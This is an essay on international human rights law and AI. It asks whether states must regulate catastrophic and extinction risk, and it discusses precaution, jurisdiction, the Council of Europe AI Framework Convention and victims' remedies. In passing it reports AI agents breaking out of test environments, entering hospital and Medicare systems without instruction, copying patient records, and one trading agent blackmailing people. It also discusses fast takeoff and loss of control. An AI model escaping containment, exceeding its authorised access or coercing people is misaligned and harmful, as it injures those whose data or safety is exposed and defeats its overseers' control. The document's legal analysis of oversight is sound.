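Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to address the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They accept that nobody knows how probable this is. But they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The argument has four main steps:

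1. **The threat need not come from a person.** The duty to protect life covered the mudslide in *Budayeva*, and General Comment 36 also mentions disease and environmental damage. It should therefore cover a dangerous AI system, even one that people no longer control.
2. **The threat need not be imminent or certain.** States must act on foreseeable threats. They must regulate dangerous activities before an accident, and hospitals before any particular patient is at risk.
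3. **Precaution informs the right to life.** Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Human rights bodies already use this principle in environmental cases.
4. **States must therefore regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it.** They must keep assessing the risks, pass laws on licensing and supervision, and hold those responsible to account.

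The article does not specify what form the regulation should take. It rejects developers' excuse that their systems are too complex to predict, and argues that a developer who knows the risk is grave and goes ahead anyway should bear more responsibility.

A court would probably accept that the threat need not come from a person. If a state must protect people from mudslides, it should not matter that software has no intentions. The claim about imminence is weaker. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to Torres Strait Islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found violations of the islanders' rights to family life and culture, but it rejected their right-to-life claim, reasoning that this period gave Australia time to protect or relocate them. The case shows that a distant danger can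 fall under the right to life, but that a state may not be in breach while it still has time to act.

The European Court has also rejected claims from people who could not show that a danger was imminent. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), residents near a nuclear power station wanted a court to hear their challenge to its licence. They failed because they had not shown that the station put them in specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues treat this as part of an older, restrictive approach. But the Court still required a "real and imminent" risk in *Cannavacciuolo*, although it interpreted those words generously.

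Someone who fears AI-caused extinction could reply that sea levels rise slowly enough for a government to respond, whereas an AI system might become uncontrollable very quickly. The article describes a possible "fast takeoff", in which a system improves itself from below human ability to far above it within months or even minutes. In that case, a government might have no later chance to act. This is a good reason not to apply *Billy* mechanically, but it relies on one uncertain prediction, a fast takeoff, to show that another, extinction, is urgent.

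### Is precaution a general rule of international law?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a statement of environmental principles that governments adopted at a UN conference. States have written similar provisions into treaties on climate change, biodiversity, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring companies to mine the deep seabed must act even on incomplete evidence if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". It also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

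Druzin and colleagues go further and call precaution a general principle of international law that now covers AI. Their own footnotes cite good evidence against this. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel in 2006 found the debate over its general status unresolved. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in environmental law, argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, was more favourable in its July 2025 opinion on climate change, but it treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules on climate. That does not establish an independent duty to regulate every uncertain technology.

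The argument does not need such a general principle. The right to life already binds states, and human rights bodies have used precaution to interpret it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did so in a 2017 advisory opinion, and the European Court did something similar for the right to private life in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about industrial pollution. A court could extend this method to AI, but it would have to justify doing so, because General Comment 36 endorses precaution only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

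Precaution can also permit regulation without requiring it. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted dangerous AI systems could make the same argument if another state called the restriction a disguised trade barrier. This use of precaution is better established than a duty to regulate, but it does not help people whose government does not want to regulate.

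### Who has to prove that a system is safe?

The strongest version of precaution reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry out a dangerous activity must show that it is safe. Argentina argued for this reversal against Uruguay in the *Pulp Mills* case, which concerned factories on a river the two countries share. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2010. It said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty between the two countries, but did not therefore reverse the burden of proof.

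Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, but consider it logical for AI because developers hold most of the information. They would keep a product off the market until its developers fully understood its possible effects, including any threat of extinction. Taken literally, this requirement would stop the release of almost every advanced model, because even the designers cannot fully explain how their models work.

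A more limited version would be workable. *Pulp Mills* was about who must prove a breach in an international court, so a government can still require a company to prove safety before it receives a licence, as governments already do with medicines. A regulator could ask a laboratory for evidence that its agent cannot leave a test environment, without demanding a complete theory of the model. International law allows this rule, but *Pulp Mills* makes it harder to argue that precaution requires it.

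### Do the environmental cases apply to AI?

The environmental cases resemble AI. In both, companies create a danger for people who have not agreed to it and often do not know about it, and the companies understand that danger better than the government or the victims do. Some of the damage may also be irreversible, so compensation is a poor substitute for prevention.

But the uncertainty about AI is different. In *Cannavacciuolo*, nobody doubted that the waste existed or that dioxins could cause cancer, and the uncertainty was about the effects on particular residents. In *Öneryıldız*, experts knew how methane explodes. Druzin and colleagues distinguish dangers whose probability is unclear from dangers whose existence scientists dispute, and they put extinction by AI in the second group. The environmental judgments give them little direct support on extinction, because a judge would first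 have to decide how many experts must be worried to establish that the danger exists.

The answer is different for smaller disasters. By late 2026, governments knew that AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' computers without being instructed to. They were unsure only about when it would happen again, to whom, and how much damage it would do, which is much closer to the uncertainty about illegal waste. A state could not reasonably wait for a death before requiring developers to contain such agents.

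Evidence for one of these two claims can easily seem to prove the other. An agent that enters a medical data portal shows that unauthorised access is a real risk. It is also some evidence about loss of control, but it does not show that a later system could kill everyone. Many of the same precautions would help with both risks, such as limits on network access, automatic monitoring and a tested way to shut an agent down. A court could require a government to regulate the known risk without deciding whether extinction is plausible.

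Courts have also had little time to apply the duty to protect in cases about AI. One of the European Court's first judgments on the technology, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), concerned facial recognition that the state itself used, when police searched for a peaceful protester. Stoyanova observes that human rights standards on AI are not yet very precise.

### How much choice do states keep?

Even if a state must regulate, it can usually choose how, a freedom the European Court calls the margin of appreciation. The Court will not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, who have to set priorities with limited money and staff. A government might license developers of advanced agents, make them liable for all damage, or require independent tests. A court would be unlikely to insist on one of these if another worked.

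The choice has limits. In its 2024 judgment on Swiss climate policy, *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court gave states little freedom over whether to set adequate climate targets but much more over how to meet them. In *Cannavacciuolo* it accepted that Italy had wide latitude but still examined whether it had responded to the waste systematically and on time. Italy relied almost entirely on measures taken after 2013, two decades after it learned of the problem.

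Applied to AI, this approach would make some failures easier to prove than others. An applicant could show that the government had never studied the risks of internal agents, had no authority that could inspect them, or had ignored reports of break-ins. It would be much harder to show that the government should have required human approval for every agent instead of automatic monitoring, because experts could reasonably disagree about which is safer. The duty to find out about the danger is therefore the strictest part in practice, though it is less burdensome to fulfil than restricting the technology.

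Article 3 of the Framework Convention preserves these duties, so a party that chose "other appropriate measures" would still owe them.

### The objection that regulation costs too much

Some critics reject the precautionary policy that this argument would require. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulation would slow AI's large and certain benefits, while experts disagree about whether AI threatens human existence. He thinks the danger is not imminent, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wrote in 2019 that a precautionary approach would reduce innovation, growth and social progress. They do not oppose all regulation, but think that exaggerated fears lead to unnecessary barriers where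 existing or more carefully designed rules would be enough.

Druzin and colleagues reply that international law calls for cost-effective precautions, meaning those that achieve a given level of safety as cheaply as possible. This differs from a cost-benefit test, which determines whether that level of safety is worth paying for at all. They also cite Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* (2005) is the critics' main authority. Sunstein argues that strong versions of precaution are paralysing, since both regulation and inaction carry risks, but he makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability and proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for them.

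The reply shows that governments need not prove a net benefit before they act, but it doesn't settle how much safety they should require. A worldwide ban on training large models might be the cheapest way to bring the risk close to zero, and cost-effectiveness alone gives no reason to reject it. AI could also save lives, and Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use it to control disease and protect the right to life. A rule that delayed a cure by five years would therefore lead to deaths as well as financial costs.

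The critics' argument is good against sweeping bans but much weaker against inexpensive precautions. A requirement to report serious incidents, or to test an agent's containment before connecting it to the internet, would be unlikely to end medical research. The argument for waiting until more is known is also unconvincing if the government does nothing to find out more. Private laboratories hold much of the relevant evidence, so regulators may not learn of it unless the law gives them access. *Cannavacciuolo* is strongest on this point, because the Court did not let Italy rely on uncertainty that the state had failed to investigate.

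### When the developer is in another country

Most leading AI developers are in the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Some important laboratories are in Europe, including Mistral in France and Google DeepMind in Britain. But even where a developer's government is a party, people in other countries may be unable to rely on the Convention against that government.

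The main obstacle is *Duarte Agostinho*, which the European Court decided in April 2024. Six young people in Portugal complained that 33 states had done too little about climate change. A state owes duties under the European Convention to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. The applicants argued that the other 32 states had jurisdiction over them because those states controlled emissions that harmed people in Portugal. The Court rejected this argument because, if control over the source of harm were enough, people almost anywhere in the world could bring claims against any European state. The complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

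Suppose the laboratory with the internal agent is in France and the hospital is in Germany. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, the patients would probably fail if they argued that France had jurisdiction merely because it could have regulated the laboratory. They might do better with *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), in which two people living abroad complained that British intelligence agencies might have intercepted their messages. The Court held that any interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies would have intercepted and searched the messages. The patients could argue that the interference with their own privacy took place in France, where the laboratory stored and used their records. The complaint in *Wieder* was about state agencies, however, and the Court might not apply the same reasoning to a private company.

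The patients could instead bring a claim against Germany, which has jurisdiction over people in its own hospitals. Germany must do what is reasonably within its power, wherever the developer is. It could require hospitals to secure their systems, set conditions for the sale of foreign AI agents, and ask France for help. If the laboratory were in California and sold nothing in Germany, the German government would have far less influence over it, and a court could not fairly blame Germany for failing to inspect it.

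Other human rights bodies are more willing to hold the developer's state responsible. In its 2017 opinion, the Inter-American Court said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused the damage began on the state's territory or under its effective control. Druzin and colleagues say this principle "clearly" applies to AI. The reasoning suits AI agents, which can do harm abroad without anyone leaving the country. But the opinion was about environmental damage, and the court was interpreting the American Convention on Human Rights, to which neither the United States nor Canada is a party.

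The Covenant matters more because the United States ratified it in 1992. General Comment 36 tells states to regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life abroad. On that view, the American government would have to take reasonable steps to stop a California laboratory's AI agent from endangering patients in Australia. But the United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. China, home to the other large group of leading developers, has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

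Druzin and colleagues respond to these gaps by arguing that the right to life is part of customary law, so it binds every state whether or not it has joined a particular treaty. This is a strong argument against arbitrary killing by officials, which states almost universally accept as unlawful. But it does not follow that states also accept a customary duty to regulate private AI laboratories for the benefit of foreigners, and the American position on the Covenant is evidence that at least one major state does not.

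A government can also rely on duties that states owe to each other. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. *Pulp Mills* confirmed a related duty to use due diligence to prevent significant environmental damage across borders, although Argentina failed to meet its burden of proof. Australia could invoke these rules over an American AI agent that entered its Medicare portal. It would have to show that the United States knew of the danger or should have done more to prevent it, and that a rule about mines or pollution also covers software. Only the Australian government could bring the claim, so the people whose data was at risk would depend on its willingness to do so.

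## Who checks compliance, and what can a victim do?

The Convention would not create an international body to hear complaints from people harmed by an AI system. Governments would supervise one another, and victims would have to rely on the authorities and courts of their own countries. In Europe, they could then go to the European Court of Human Rights, which cannot enforce the AI Convention but may use it to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights.

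### Governments supervising governments

Once the Convention is in force, representatives of its parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. Article 23 lets them examine how the Convention is working, including the effects of each party's declaration about private companies. They can recommend interpretations, propose amendments, exchange information and hold public hearings. They must consult "periodically", but the treaty sets no timetable. The Secretary General calls a meeting when one seems necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for one.

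The Conference's recommendations will not be binding, but according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. If the Conference recommended that a laboratory's own use of an agent count as making it "available for use", a government could still apply the research exemption to its laboratories, but it would be going against the parties' shared opinion.

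Under Article 24, each party must report on its measures for public bodies and private companies within two years of joining, and periodically after that. If the treaty entered into force on 1 April 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029, by which time developers would probably have replaced their agents several times. The article does not require the Conference to check or publish the reports. It leaves the process to the Conference's own rules, which the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of entry into force. Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify to decisively influence those rules. These states could agree on a strict review, but a single party that kept objecting could block it.

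If one party believes that another is breaking the treaty, Article 29 requires them to try to settle the dispute by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They could agree to arbitration, but neither could force the other into it. The Conference can help only by giving non-binding advice.

### What an expert committee could add

The Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention, on violence against women, also has a committee of governments, but it adds GREVIO, a group of 10 to 15 independent experts who evaluate each country and publish their findings. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026) announces one of these evaluations, in which the experts praised Ukraine's measures to protect women despite the war.

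Besides the government's own account, GREVIO can take evidence from campaign groups and national human rights bodies, and it can visit the country if it needs more information. If it receives reliable information that a problem needs immediate attention to prevent serious violations, it can demand an urgent report and open an inquiry. It cannot decide individual complaints or award compensation. The committee of governments elects GREVIO's members.

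A similar committee for AI could have responded to the Hugging Face break-in by asking every party which of its laboratories ran comparable tests. It could have questioned regulators and outside security experts, then published its conclusions even if some governments disliked them. The Conference could ask for the same information, but the treaty gives it no power to visit a country or open an inquiry.

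Article 23 lets the Conference propose ways to bring in experts, so the Conference might get an advisory panel. Giving that panel GREVIO's powers over every party would require all parties to accept an amendment. A separate protocol would be easier to adopt, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

### National oversight bodies

Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Because the article is outside Chapters II to VI, it applies whichever method a party has declared. A government that relied on a voluntary code for private companies would still need an independent body to check the government's compliance with its duty under Article 3.

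National oversight could be the most useful part of the system, because a national body can inspect a laboratory if its government gives it the power to. But a government could set up a weak body. The drafters accept oversight from inside a government department, provided it is functionally independent. Stoyanova points out that they mention independence from the executive and the legislature but not from private companies. That omission matters because an AI regulator may have to recruit its experts from the laboratories it supervises.

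Stoyanova also traces how the negotiators weakened the article. The first draft, in 2022, provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. Later drafts removed the possibility of a ban, replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms", and finally deleted the reference to supervision. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, sets much firmer requirements. Its supervisory authorities must be able to issue decisions on violations and take part in legal proceedings, and they may impose penalties.

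### What Articles 14 and 15 offer

Articles 14 and 15 set out what a victim could expect at home. They are in Chapter IV, so a party that had chosen "other appropriate measures" would not have to apply them to private companies. A party that applied them in full would have to:

- make companies document relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected
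- ensure that this information is enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself
- give them an effective way to complain to a competent authority
- provide effective procedural safeguards, such as human review, when a system significantly affects their rights.

These duties could help the pregnant applicants significantly. Under EU law, an employer has to disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it, but those facts can be very hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it. Article 14 would go further by entitling the applicants to enough information about the agent's searches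 to contest their rejection.

They would still need a reason to ask. Article 15(2), on telling people that they are dealing with AI, covers only those who interact with a system. An applicant may never have interacted with the agent that secretly read their social media posts.

The Explanatory Report also leaves each party to decide which systems meet the "significantly" threshold and what "substantially informed" means. A government might decide that an agent had not substantially informed the recruiter's choice if it only drew up a shortlist. This would be hard to defend to applicants left off the list, because the recruiter never saw their names.

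Stoyanova objects that the threshold creates two tiers of harm, whereas human rights law generally requires a remedy for both minor and serious interferences and varies only the strength of the procedure. The objection is sound, but the practical loss is limited because Article 21 preserves existing remedies. Someone affected by a less powerful system would keep their rights under data protection or discrimination law and lose only the Convention's extra help. The test in Article 14 also concerns what the system could do, not how badly it hurt the person complaining.

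### Can a company "violate" human rights?

Article 14 provides for remedies for "violations of human rights", but only to the extent that a party's other international obligations require them. Lawyers normally use "violation" for a breach by a state, and the Explanatory Report ties the phrase to its established meaning in the treaties that contain those obligations. Article 9 instead refers to "adverse impacts", which plainly fits harm by a company. Stoyanova's review of the drafts shows that the December 2023 version of Article 14 also referred to "unlawful harm or damage to the rights of individuals and legal persons", a phrase that is not in the final text.

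On a narrow reading of Article 14, the applicants could demand a remedy from a government that had failed to protect them, but not from the retailer. There are two good arguments against this reading. First, a party that declares full application promises to apply Chapter IV to private actors, and that promise would mean little if the remedies never covered harm by companies. Second, existing human rights law sometimes requires a remedy against a private wrongdoer, as it did in *K.U. v. Finland*, the case about the false dating advertisement. A government could avoid the dispute by giving victims a clear right to sue companies under national law.

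### People who never dealt with the agent

A right to contest a decision is of little use to the hospital's patients, because the internal agent did not refuse them anything. They need someone to tell them about the copied records, delete the copies and compensate them for any harm.

Article 14 helps them somewhat because it does not limit "affected persons" to a system's users and lets them, where appropriate, contest the use of the system itself. They could ask an authority to stop the laboratory from running the agent with internet access. But they would first have to know about the break-in, and the article sets no deadline for telling them. After the Medicare breach, even the agency responsible for the portal heard nothing from OpenAI for almost three months.

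Information sent to a regulator may therefore help these patients more than information they have to request. A data protection authority that could read the agent's logs might find the copied records before any patient suspected anything. The Explanatory Report also mentions complaints by public interest organisations where domestic law allows them. A patients' association could then complain on behalf of people who do not yet know they are victims.

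In the EU, the patients would have stronger rights under data protection law. A hospital that discovers a breach must normally report it to the authority within 72 hours, and must tell patients if the risk to them is high. Patients can also claim compensation from a company responsible for unlawfully processing their data. The trading agent's blackmail victims know they have been harmed, but nobody controls the agent's copies, so the victims have no operator to challenge. They need the police to trace the developer, and they need a national liability law that lets them sue it.

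### How courts could use the Convention

Judges hearing such claims could use the Convention to decide what older and vaguer laws require. The legal scholar Jacques Ziller, whom Stoyanova cites, expects the European Court of Human Rights to use it as an aid to interpretation. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade union rights, the Court relied partly on international standards that Turkey had not accepted, because they showed common ground among European states.

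The Framework Convention has wide support by that measure. By late October 2026, 15 of the Council of Europe's 46 members had signed it, and the EU's ratification covers another 27. But states can agree on "adequate" oversight without agreeing that a laboratory must watch an agent overnight. The Court could cite the Convention to show that governments recognise a duty to oversee private AI, but it would have to find the details of that duty elsewhere, perhaps in the AI Act.

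In Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025), Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge of the Court, expects it to develop its case law cautiously, step by step, and to consider any emerging consensus in national, EU and international law. He also expects AI cases to arrive only after national authorities have applied their own rules. Applicants must normally exhaust the remedies in their own country first, which can take years. Countries that have accepted Protocol 16 to the European Convention on Human Rights have a quicker route. There, the highest courts can ask the Court for a non-binding opinion while a case is pending.

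National courts can act without waiting for the European Court of Human Rights. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect private life. The judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights and did not need an AI treaty. Because SyRI was a government system, the case is a less direct precedent for claims against companies.

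Hoxtell suggests that the Framework Convention would give national judges clearer benchmarks. Inside the EU, Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments should align with the Convention's. EU judges already try to interpret EU laws consistently with treaties the Union has joined. This can settle what an unclear duty requires, but it cannot extend the duty to assess to the retailer, which the AI Act leaves out.

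### Who is a victim when everyone is at risk?

Only someone who claims to be a victim of a violation can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The patients and the pregnant applicants would have little difficulty meeting this requirement, because they were harmed themselves. People who fear that a future AI agent will escape would have more difficulty, because they face the same danger as everyone else and the Court does not hear complaints brought only in the public interest.

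The Court considered a shared risk of this kind in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court required individuals to show high exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection, and the four women failed this test. But the association could bring the case because it existed to defend people against climate change and represented those at risk. It did not have to prove that any member would have qualified alone. The association won because Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life and because the Swiss courts had not properly examined its complaint.

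An association concerned about AI could argue that its members are in a similar position, because they cannot protect themselves individually and the damage might be irreversible before any of them could prove a personal injury. However, the Court based its rule on the special features of climate change, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it refused to extend the rule to associations complaining about the waste near Naples. Individuals living in the affected municipalities could bring that case, even though millions of others shared the risk.

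That approach is hard to apply to an agent that can reach any connected computer, because there is no map of the people it endangers. A claim about a known weakness in one hospital's systems would have a better chance than a claim about human extinction, since the patients could at least show why they were more exposed than the public. A government could also let associations bring cases in its own courts over its failure to regulate dangerous agents, even if the Strasbourg court would not hear them.
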